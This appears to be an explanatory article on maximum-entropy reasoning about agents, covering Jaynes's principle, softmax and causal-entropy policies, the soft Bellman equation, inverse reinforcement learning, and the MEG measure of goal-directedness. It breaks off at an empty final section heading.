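# Maximum-entropy principles as a basis for defining agency and goal-directed behaviour

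## What is the maximum-entropy principle, and what does it have to do with agents?

The maximum-entropy principle is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available facts do not settle them. Many probability distributions usually fit the same facts, and the rule is to choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the outcome. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as a new basis for statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives heat and pressure from the motion of many particles. It later spread to statistics, image processing and machine learning.

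Researchers have also applied the maximum-entropy principle to agents, systems that act to achieve goals, such as people, animals, robots and some software. Some use it to predict what an agent will do from a rough idea of what the agent wants and how well it usually does. Others use it to measure how goal-directed a system is, and a few propose that maximising some kind of entropy is what makes a thing an agent. These projects share most of their mathematics, so it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

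### Surprise, entropy and divergence

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p, so a certain outcome carries no surprise and a rare one carries a lot. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Heads carries 0.22 nats here and tails 1.61. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

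H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For this coin the sum is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats (one bit), which is the most any coin can have. A coin with two heads has zero entropy, and a fair six-sided die has log 6, about 1.79 nats.

These figures take for granted that whoever predicts the coin has the right probabilities. Suppose instead that outcomes follow a distribution p while the observer predicts with some other distribution q. The observer's average surprise is then the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log q(x). Someone who believes the 0.8 coin to be fair has a surprise of 0.69 nats at every toss, where a well-informed person averages 0.50. The excess of 0.19 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

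KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance. Someone who expects 80% heads from a fair coin incurs an average excess surprise of 0.22 nats, while someone who expects a fair coin when it lands heads 80% of the time incurs 0.19. The KL divergence also arises in scoring predictions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that training a language model amounts to reducing a KL divergence, because the model's average surprise at human text equals that divergence plus the entropy of human writing, which training cannot change.

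Entropy is related to KL divergence by H(p) = log n − KL(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution over n outcomes. (For the coin, 0.50 = 0.69 − 0.19.) Raising the entropy of a distribution therefore means moving it towards uniform, which acts as a default. Where another default makes more sense, one can use it in place of u, as the reference distribution, and minimise the divergence from it.

### Jaynes's principle and the loaded die

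The entropy formula for communication comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, and saw that the formula had the same form as the entropy Boltzmann and Gibbs had used for gases. He did not think this was a coincidence. In his view, anyone reasoning from partial information, including a physicist who knows only the average energy of a gas, should choose the distribution that fits the known facts and is otherwise "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" (Jaynes 1957, *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*). This is the distribution with the highest entropy that fits those facts, because one with lower entropy would assume something the physicist does not know. Statisticians and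 philosophers have disputed this argument for the procedure ever since.

Jaynes gave his best-known illustration in lectures at Brandeis in 1962, and *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) examines it. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and reports an average of 4.5 spots, where a fair die would give 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

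Many different sets of probabilities fit the reported average of 4.5. *First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) gives the example of a die that lands only on 4 or 5, half the time each. Another example is a die whose probabilities rise in equal steps from face to face, which *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) derives by maximising a different measure of spread. The table compares both with Jaynes's answer.

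| Face | Maximum entropy | Equal steps | Only 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.614 | 1.595 | 0.693 |

Each number in the maximum-entropy column is about 1.449 times the one above it. That constant ratio follows from the constraint being an average. Write p_i for the probability of face i and x_i for its number of spots. The task is to make −Σ p_i log p_i as large as possible while the probabilities sum to 1 and the average Σ p_i x_i equals 4.5. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a coefficient to each constraint and looks for the stationary point of the combined expression:

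−Σ p_i log p_i + α(Σ p_i − 1) + λ(Σ p_i x_i − 4.5)

At the stationary point the derivative with respect to every p_i is zero:

−log p_i − 1 + α + λx_i = 0

So the logarithm of each probability is a straight line in the number of spots, and the probability itself is an exponential:

p_i = exp(λx_i) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λx_j)

The coefficient α only makes the probabilities sum to 1, and Z takes its place. The only number left to adjust is λ, which is chosen to give the required average. For an average of 4.5, the numerical solution is λ = 0.371, and exp(0.371) is the ratio of 1.449 between successive faces. An average of 5 needs a λ of about 0.63, which makes the probabilities rise more steeply from face to face. When the average is 3.5, λ is 0 and the die is fair.

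We can use KL divergence to confirm that this stationary point is the maximum. Let q be any other distribution that averages 4.5. The cross-entropy of q under Jaynes's probabilities p is log Z − 4.5λ, which depends on q only through its average and so equals 1.614 for every such q. The cross-entropy of p under itself has the same value and is the entropy H(p), so KL(q‖p) = H(p) − H(q). KL divergence is positive whenever q differs from p, so every other distribution with this average has lower entropy than p.

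The derivation does not depend on dice. If x is energy, the result is the Boltzmann distribution of physics, with λ as a (negative) inverse temperature. If the facts include several averages, each has its own multiplier and its own term in the exponent, as Jaynes (1968) sets out in *Prior Probabilities*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who is critical of the principle as a general method of inference, gives the same derivation in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). The exponential form never gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, which matters for imperfect agents. With an average of 5, the equal-steps approach has to rule out faces 1 and 2, while Jaynes's gives them probabilities of about 2% and 4%. The exception, which *The maximum entropy state* covers, is an average equal to the lowest or highest possible value. An average of 6 requires every throw to be a six, which no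 finite λ can produce.

The probabilities in the table describe somebody's knowledge of the die. Jaynes illustrated this with two observers. Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities, and Mr. B knows those and a third. Mr. B's distribution generally has the lower entropy, but neither man has reasoned badly. If a long experiment persistently contradicts Mr. A's distribution, he learns that he left out a relevant constraint. Jaynes thought the principle was most useful in such cases, and his example was the failure of classical statistical mechanics to predict heat capacities, an early clue to quantum theory.

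### A mouse, some cheese and the intentional stance

Applying the principle to agents requires a way to describe what an agent does and what its goal might be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a block of cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

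A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An example is "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, wherever it lies". A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent is supposed to want it, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Expected utility is the average of these numbers under a policy. It is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the example policy, 1 for perfect play and 0 for random movement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Those preferences determine the utility function only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, so +10 and −10 would represent the same preferences as +1 and −1.

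If the cheese is several moves away, the natural model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (here, the positions of the mouse and the cheese), actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the mouse reached its current square. The utility received at each step is called reward, and a policy's score is its expected total reward. If the mouse can smell the direction of the cheese but doesn't know its own position, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP.

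None of this settles whether the mouse really wants cheese. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, which he called taking the intentional stance. We can do this without learning anything about the system's inner life. Levine accepts that with a calculator or a compiler, the goals belong to the human operator and not the software. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator ascribes a goal to it by asking what it was trying to do.

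Dennett's criterion cannot yet be used in calculations, because "the mouse wants cheese" does not assign probabilities to the mouse's actions. If it means that the mouse always takes the best action, a wrong turn has probability zero, and the first one brings infinite surprise. A mouse that errs one time in five would then score worse than random, which seems wrong. The criterion needs a distribution over actions that reflects the supposed goal, the mouse's level of success, and as little else as possible.

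The maximum-entropy principle is one way to choose among policies that fit what an observer knows. Suppose the observer knows only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. The mouse might find the cheese every time it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right, or it might go the right way with probability 0.8 on both sides. The first policy has an average entropy of 0.34 nats and the second 0.50, so the principle selects the second. The observer has no reason to think the mouse does better on one side, and this policy doesn't assume that it does. In general, replacing the die's spots with utility leads to the softmax policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). The multiplier β, called the inverse temperature, measures how strongly the agent favours better actions.

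### An observer's ignorance, an agent's cost, an agent's aim

In the mouse example, entropy measures the observer's uncertainty. Wolpert's *Information Theory* treats the players of a game the same way. An outsider learns each player's average score and wants the best estimate of how they play. The players need not be random. The mouse's wrong turns might follow strictly from a draught that the observer cannot feel, and a second observer who could feel it would, like Mr. B, assign a distribution with lower entropy. Anyone basing a definition of agency on this use of entropy would have to show that goal-based predictions beat chance for the systems people regard as agents and not for others. They would also have to show that the classification stays the same when the observer knows or chooses to record different things, or accept that agency depends partly on how a system is described.

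Entropy can also sit inside the agent's own objective. The agent then chooses its policy to maximise

expected utility + T × entropy

where T, the temperature, is the amount of utility that one nat of randomness is worth. An engineer may write such a bonus into a learning algorithm so that it keeps trying new actions. It can equally well represent a cost. Because entropy is a constant minus the divergence from uniform, the formula charges the agent T for every nat by which its policy departs from acting at random, and one can think of this as the price of working out what to do.

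The two readings are easy to confuse because they share the same algebra. The observer maximises H + β(expected utility − 0.6). Dividing by β and dropping the constant gives the agent's objective, with T = 1/β. Wolpert uses both readings in a single paper, first deriving the expression as an outsider's inference and then interpreting the entropy term as a cost of computation. But the observer only adjusts β until the model matches the mouse's record, whereas a cost inside the mouse would affect how it behaves in new situations. If the stakes double to +2 and −2 while T stays fixed, a mouse that went the right way 80% of the time should now do so 94% of the time. An observer who knows only the old average could not predict this. A defender of the cost reading would therefore need a way to measure the cost separately, perhaps in time or energy, and evidence that it grows in proportion to the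 divergence. Even then, the definition of agency would be incomplete, because the formula assumes a utility function without explaining why a system should have one.

Finally, entropy may be the agent's only goal, with no separate preference for cheese. The mouse acts to maximise the entropy of something, typically its own possible futures. It prefers a junction to a dead end because more paths lead on from a junction, and it eats because starvation would close all of them. The randomness of its present choice does not matter in itself, so the mouse could walk to the junction without hesitation. Anyone who proposes this as a definition has to say which futures count and how far ahead, without building a purpose into that choice, and then show that recognisably goal-directed behaviour follows. The definition must also exclude a gas spreading through a room, which ends up with high entropy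 too but which nobody considers an agent.

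## What decision rule follows if we know only how well an agent does?

An agent has three actions, worth 0, 1 and 2, and an observer knows only that the average value of its choices is 1.5. If the worst action has probability t, the middle one must have probability 0.5 − 2t and the best one 0.5 + t. Any t from 0 to 0.25 therefore gives a policy with this average. The table shows four of these policies.

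| Policy | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.90 |
| Best action half the time, otherwise random | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.87 |
| Never the worst action | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Never the middle action | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Under the last policy, the agent takes only the best or the worst action, which might be true, but an average of 1.5 is no evidence for it.

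The calculation that finds the first row is the one for the loaded die, with utility in place of spots. With π(a) for the probability of action a and U(a) for its value, the result is the softmax policy:

π(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

The inverse temperature β replaces λ as the Lagrange multiplier, and the constraint is now on expected utility. In this example, each action is worth one more than the last, so it is x = exp(β) times as probable. For the average utility to be 1.5, x must satisfy x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive root is about 2.303, so β = ln x is about 0.83.

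The multiplier β also measures how fast the highest possible entropy falls as the average rises. If the observer learns that the average is 1.51 rather than 1.50, that entropy falls by about 0.01 × 0.83 nats. β is 0 at an average of 1, which random choice would give. It rises to 2.38 at an average of 1.9 and goes to infinity as the average approaches 2. At an average of 0.5, β is −0.83 and the three probabilities are those for 1.50 in reverse order.

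Predicting with the softmax policy gives an average surprise of 0.90 nats whichever policy in the family the agent follows, for the same reason as with the die. Giving the middle action zero probability lowers the average surprise if the agent never takes that action, but makes the surprise infinite the first time it does.

If the agent faces many different situations and the observer knows only its overall average, the same β applies to all of them. The agent should then make mistakes more often when they lose less value, which can be checked. At β = 0.83, an agent choosing between two actions picks the better one 52% of the time if their values differ by 0.1, and 98% of the time if they differ by 5. By contrast, an agent that acts at random on a fixed share of occasions, as in the second row of the table, makes large mistakes as often as small ones.

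### Defaults other than uniform

The observer may have reason to expect some actions before hearing anything about success. Suppose the worst action is an old habit, and the reference distribution π₀ gives it probability 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. Minimising the KL divergence from π₀, with the average still fixed at 1.5, leads to

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βU(a))

The ratio x now solves x² − x − 6 = 0, so x = 3 and the probabilities are 2/14, 3/14 and 9/14. The agent does no better than before, but β has risen from 0.83 to 1.10 because reaching the same average from a worse starting point requires a stronger weighting towards good actions.

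So a value of β means little without its reference distribution, and the choices alone do not reveal that distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the computer scientist Sergey Levine (2018) points out that one can always move a non-uniform default into the reward. An agent with no habits and utilities of log 2, log 3 and log 9 would, at β = 1, choose exactly as this one does, so an observer who sees only one set of choices cannot separate habit from preference.

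### From single choices to paths

Most behaviour is a series of decisions. If nothing in the world is random, an observer can treat a whole path as a single choice and give it a probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models taxi drivers' routes this way.

Ziebart and colleagues contrast the path model with one that applies the softmax rule separately at each junction, scoring each turning by the best route beyond it. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch of road, the path model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The junction-by-junction model gives 1/2 to the separate route and 1/4 to each of the other two, and it gives different probabilities for the return trip because the roads branch in different places. They object that the best route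 need not be the most probable one in the junction-by-junction model, since a good route loses some probability at every turning it passes.

Yet the maximum-entropy principle can also give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For a single decision, maximising entropy is the same as staying close to uniform, because entropy and closeness to uniform differ only by the logarithm of the number of options. Over a journey, the number of options depends on which junctions the driver reaches, so the difference is no longer constant and the two methods can give different answers. An observer who takes "every route equally likely" as the default gets thirds, and one who takes "every turning equally likely" gets a half and two quarters. The principle does not settle which default is right, so the observer has to decide whether their ignorance concerns routes or turnings.

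### When luck enters

Chance causes a more serious problem. Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 2. Both options are worth 1 on average, so an observer who knows only how well the agent does has no reason to think it more likely to choose one than the other.

A natural way to extend the path model is to use the reference-distribution formula, with what would happen if the agent acted at random as the default. Each path's weight is then the probability of its chance events times exp(total reward). The sure payment has weight e, or 2.72. The coin toss has weight 0.5 × 1 for losing plus 0.5 × e² for winning, or 4.19. The probability of choosing the gamble is therefore 4.19 / (4.19 + 2.72), or 0.61.

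Under this distribution, an agent that gambles wins 88% of the time, even though the coin is fair. This happens because the minimisation ranged over all distributions on paths, including many that no policy could produce, so it improved the average partly by making wins more likely than the coin allows. Levine describes the error as letting the agent control the dynamics of the world, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. The penalty for always avoiding a fair coin's bad side is only log 2, however bad that side is.

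Ziebart and colleagues offered the formula in 2008 as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. This was harmless for their road network, where a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road, but the error can be large in other settings. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the example of a shortcut that leads with equal odds to the goal, for a reward of 1, or to a disaster, for a reward of −100. A longer route reaches the goal for certain. Without discounting, the path formula gives the shortcut a probability of 1/3, although its average reward is −49.5.

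Holding the odds at their true values and maximising the entropy of the whole path, states and actions together, also fails. If the agent gambles with probability g, the entropy of the path is the entropy of that choice plus g × log 2, because tossing the coin adds uncertainty. The average reward is 1 whether or not the agent gambles, so it does not restrict g, and the entropy is highest at g = 2/3. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy of a path always splits into a part due to the agent's choices and a part due to the world's transitions, and maximising the second part favours actions with uncertain outcomes for no reason connected with the agent.

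Dropping the transition part leaves the causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed as the quantity to maximise:

H(actions ‖ states) = Σ E[−log π(action at t | what is available at t)]

The sum runs over time steps. The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from ordinary conditional entropy, which conditions each action on all states, including later ones. Ordinary conditional entropy would be useless in the gamble because the payoff reveals what the agent chose, so the entropy is zero for every policy. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty about the agent's choice at the moment of choosing. It gives the gamble a probability of 0.50.

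The table sets the three rules side by side at β = 1. In each case the alternative is a sure payment of 1.

| Gamble | Average value | Path weights | Entropy of whole path | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equal odds | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 or −100, equal odds | −49.5 | 0.33 | about 0 | about 0 |

### The soft Bellman equation

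Causal entropy has a practical advantage as well, because the best policy can be worked out one step at a time. Take a Markov decision process with n steps, and suppose the observer knows the agent's expected total reward. As with a single choice, the problem is then to maximise expected reward plus 1/β times entropy, which is now the causal entropy:

E[Σ (r(s,a) − (1/β) log π(a|s))]

Each action contributes its reward plus 1/β times its own surprise. (This assumes a positive β, meaning an agent that does better than chance.)

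Start with the last decision, in some state s. Nothing follows it, so the task is to choose π to maximise the average of r(s,a) − (1/β) log π(a|s). Define

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βr(s,a))

and let π* be the softmax policy, exp(β[r(s,a) − V(s)]). Writing out the KL divergence between π and π* shows that the quantity to maximise equals

V(s) − (1/β) KL(π‖π*)

This is largest when π = π*, so the softmax policy is the best one, and V(s) is what it achieves.

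Now step back to the decision before. An action there brings its immediate reward and then leads, with known probabilities, to a state whose V is already known. Call the sum of the two Q. The problem has the same form as the last decision, with Q in place of r, so it has the same solution. Repeating this back to the first step gives three equations:

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s')

V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_t(s,a))

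π_t(a|s) = exp(β[Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)])

The first two make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning algorithms, takes the largest Q in the second line. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum and approaches it as β grows. Ziebart and colleagues derived the recursion in 2010 by differentiating the full constrained problem, and Gleave and Toyer write out every step of that longer proof. MacDermott and colleagues find β by raising it when the model's expected utility is below the agent's and lowering it when the model's is above.

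The first line averages over the world's randomness, so a fair gamble is worth the same as its expected payment. The second line takes the smoothed maximum over the agent's own options, which is higher than the value of even the best option. For the three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, with β = 0.83, V is 2.58, which is the expected utility of 1.5 plus 1.08, the entropy of 0.90 nats divided by β.

The soft Bellman equation values a choice above its best option, and this excess affects what the model predicts at earlier steps. Suppose a mouse with β = 1 chooses between a corridor that ends in cheese worth 1 and a junction with two exits, one leading to the same amount of cheese and the other to nothing. Ordinary planning is indifferent between the two, but the soft Bellman equation gives the junction a probability of 0.58 because of the empty exit. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis,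 2026), an axiomatic treatment of the softmax rule, interprets the excess as an option premium, the value of choosing an outcome instead of having it imposed. That interpretation makes entropy something the agent cares about. If entropy represents only the observer's ignorance, the mouse doesn't prefer junctions. The probability is higher because the observer counts two paths through the junction and one through the corridor, giving each the same prior weight. Dividing the weight equally at each turning instead would lower the probability to 0.41.

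Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the lowest worst-case surprise of any way of predicting an agent's actions one after another from what has already happened. The worst case covers every policy that fits the known averages. This extends the 0.90-nat result for three actions to sequences. They note that maximising other kinds of entropy and averaging over future states does not give this guarantee.

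### Inferring what an agent wants

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the utility function. These formulas have mostly been used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where the observer infers that function from behaviour. Reward is typically assumed to be a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of features the observer can count, such as minutes of driving, miles of motorway or sharp left turns.

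Abbeel and Ng had earlier proposed looking for a policy whose average feature counts match the agent's. If reward is a weighted sum of those features, a policy with the same averages earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. But many policies usually match, and many sets of weights are consistent with the behaviour, including all zeros, which would make any behaviour optimal. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy. Each feature average is then a constraint, and its multiplier is that feature's weight.

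Suppose a commuter can take a motorway in 10 minutes or a back road in 14, and takes the motorway on four days out of five. The odds are 4 to 1, so the weighted scores of the two routes must differ by log 4, or 1.39. The back road takes 4 minutes longer, so the weight on time is −0.35 per minute. If the back road also has two more left turns, any pair of weights on time and turns that gives the same total difference fits equally well. To separate the two weights, the observer needs trips on which time and turns vary separately.

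For larger problems a program finds the weights by repeated correction:

1. Start with any weights and solve the soft Bellman equation for them.
2. Compute the average feature counts of the resulting policy.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the agent collects more of than the model does, and lower the weight of each that it collects less of.
4. Repeat until the averages match.

The final weights also make the observed behaviour most probable. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two criteria give the same correction at every step, provided reward is linear in the weights. Researchers often replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The matching argument then no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

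The taxi study used 12 weeks of position data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. It described each route by 22 counts, mostly miles on different kinds of road and numbers of different kinds of turn. The fitted weights corresponded to a penalty in seconds for each of them, along with a fixed 1.4 seconds for every new segment. The model predicted withheld trips better than the models it was compared with.

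The softmax form matters most when the agent is imperfect. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues recorded five short flights of a simulated helicopter whose controller made random errors while trying to hover. A competing method searched for a cost function that would make those flights optimal, but none exists, and the controller it produced flew badly. The entropy method only has to match the averages of the flights, and some randomized policy can always do that.

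Causal entropy remains the standard choice. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend it to large populations in which each member responds to what the others do. One of their examples is the spread of malware.

### Control as inference

Levine's paper derives the same equations from Bayes' rule, without using constraints on averages. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this step was optimal", to each time step and sets its probability to exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. It then infers which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

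exp(r) can be a probability only if no reward is positive, so we subtract 2 from every payment in the gamble. The sure option now pays −1 and is "optimal" with probability 0.37. The gamble pays −2 or 0, so it is "optimal" with probability 0.14 or 1, which averages 0.57. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the gamble, given that the action is "optimal", as 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.37), which is 0.61 again.

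The result agrees with the path weights because the formula is the same. The inference by Bayes' rule is valid, because learning that things went well is evidence about the coin as well as the action. It raises the probability that the coin landed favourably from 0.5 to 0.88. But an agent deciding what to do cannot assume that things will go well. The calculation replaces the average of V over the next states with log E[exp(V)], which the best outcome can dominate even when it is unlikely.

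To fix this, Levine considers only distributions that keep the world's probabilities fixed and vary the policy, and finds the one closest to the Bayesian answer in KL divergence. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the nearest member of a simpler family. The solution is the soft Bellman equation with the plain average restored.

This derivation is useful because it lets engineers apply approximate inference algorithms to planning and learning. However, it gives no independent reason to believe in the softmax rule. The exponential appears in the rule because it is built into the definition of "optimal", and a different function of reward would have produced a different rule. In the maximum-entropy derivation, by contrast, the exponential follows from the choice of entropy and from the constraint being on an average.

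### What behaviour leaves undetermined

In the softmax formula, β and U appear only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β changes no probability. The commuter's 0.35 per minute could mean that a minute is worth 1 unit and β is 0.35, or that a minute is worth a tenth of a unit and β is 3.5. The same behaviour therefore fits both someone who cares about time but chooses carelessly and someone who cares little about time but chooses precisely.

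Watching an agent for longer, or in more environments with the same β, does not separate β from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards in the soft Bellman equation by a positive number and dividing β by the same number multiplies Q and V by that number and leaves βQ unchanged. Many authors therefore set β to 1 and let the reward absorb it, which Levine notes loses no generality. MacDermott and colleagues instead fit β separately for each utility function, so that their measure of goal-directedness does not depend on the units of utility. The sign of β is also a convention, because an agent that seeks cheese with β = −0.83 is the same as one that avoids cheese with β = 0.83.

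Other ambiguities concern the shape of the reward, not its scale. If we add 1 to the mouse's reward for every step towards the cheese and subtract 1 for every step away, these changes add up to the same total on every path from the start to the cheese, so its policy does not change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which reward functions are indistinguishable under each of the usual models of behaviour. They cite a result by Cao and colleagues that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity for causal-entropy policies. They also warn that the inferred reward depends on the assumed relation between preferences and behaviour, which in humans is far more complicated than any of these models.

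If entropy is a fixed penalty inside the agent, the mouse should err less when the stakes double. The ambiguity of scale also makes this prediction harder to test. An experimenter can double the amount of cheese, but that doubles the utility only if twice as much cheese is worth twice as much to the mouse. If the success rate did not rise, a defender of the fixed penalty could reply that the mouse had no use for the extra cheese. To rule that out, the experimenter would need to measure what cheese is worth to the mouse without relying on the same choices.

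## Can maximum entropy measure how goal-directed a system is?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) quantifies Dennett's criterion by measuring how much ascribing a goal to a system helps predict its behaviour. An observer predicts the system's actions twice, first assuming it pursues a given goal with some degree of skill, then assuming it acts at random. The score, in nats, is how much lower the average surprise is under the first assumption.

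MacDermott and colleagues introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in 2024. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues had already proposed treating agency as goal-directedness in *Agency from a causal perspective*, so for them a measure of goal-directedness also measures agency. The entropy in MEG represents the observer's uncertainty about the system's behaviour. MEG uses softmax policies only as predictions, so a high score does not imply that the system randomises or that thinking uses any of its resources.

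### Causal influence diagrams

To judge what a mouse's moves achieve, the observer needs a model of what causes what. A causal Bayesian network has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes with arrows into it. The mouse's network has three nodes: the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow runs from the cheese's side to the move, because the mouse sees the cheese, and arrows run from both the cheese's side and the move to the outcome. To work out what would happen if somebody pushed the mouse to the left, the observer fixes the move at "left" and leaves the other tables unchanged.

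A causal influence diagram is a network of this kind whose nodes are decisions, chance events and utilities. MacDermott and colleagues convert the mouse's network into a causal influence diagram by relabelling the move as a decision, removing its table, and adding a utility node that depends on the outcome. A policy supplies the missing table, so the observer can compare the mouse's actual policy with any other it might have had in the same surroundings. The utility node is a hypothesis about what the mouse wants, not something found inside the mouse, and the observer can swap it for another.

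The arrows in a diagram have to match the real causal relationships. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) presents pairs of diagrams that have the same probabilities under every policy, but only one diagram in each pair correctly shows which variables the agent has reason to control.

### The mouse that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the hypothesis is that it values cheese at +1 and no cheese at −1. The observer first collects the predictions this hypothesis allows. For each attainable expected utility, the prediction is the policy with the highest causal entropy. MacDermott and colleagues include every attainable expected utility because they do not want to assume that only optimal agents have goals.

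In this example, the attainable levels run from −1 to 1. The maximum-entropy policy for a level u goes towards the cheese with probability (1 + u)/2, whichever side the cheese is on. Any Markov decision process has exactly one such policy for each attainable level, and it is the softmax policy that solves the soft Bellman equation for some β between −∞ and ∞.

MEG is the score of whichever policy in this family predicts the agent best:

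MEG(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π_m(action | what the agent observes) − log(1/k))]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π_m ranges over the family, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and k is the number of options at each decision. The second logarithm corresponds to predicting that the agent behaves randomly.

The best prediction of the 80% mouse is the policy with the same expected utility, 0.6. The paper gives this utility as 0.8, which is the mouse's success rate, but this does not affect the result. The softmax rule gives the right move a probability of exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random prediction gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. This is also the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and a fair one.

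| Moves towards the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that does only slightly better than chance scores very little, and the score rises fastest near perfection.

A lopsided mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its expected utility is also 0.6, and it also scores 0.19, although its policy is 0.36 nats away from random. The other 0.16 nats or so come from its better performance on the left, which a desire for cheese does not explain. In a Markov decision process, an agent's score depends only on its expected utility. This follows from a formula that Gleave and Toyer derive for inverse reinforcement learning,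 in which the average log-probability of an agent's actions under a softmax model depends on the agent only through its expected reward. MEG for a known goal therefore equals the entropy of random behaviour minus the highest entropy a policy can have while doing as well as the agent.

### The score as evidence

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. If the mouse gets the cheese on 16 trials out of 20, that record is exp(20 × 0.193), or about 47, times as probable under the softmax model with β = log 2 as under random movement. More decisions can provide more evidence, so a mediocre mouse that makes 20 decisions can score higher than a perfect mouse that makes only one. This makes it hard to compare scores from problems of different sizes.

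An observer who has only a record of trials can replace the expectation with the average over that record. Choosing the best β after seeing the record pushes the score up, so this estimate is biased, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0. Over four trials, it has a 50% chance of getting the cheese once or three times, which gives an estimate of 0.13, and a one-in-eight chance of getting it never or always, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.15. The bias shrinks as the record grows, but a small positive score from few trials doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

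### Why use a family of policies?

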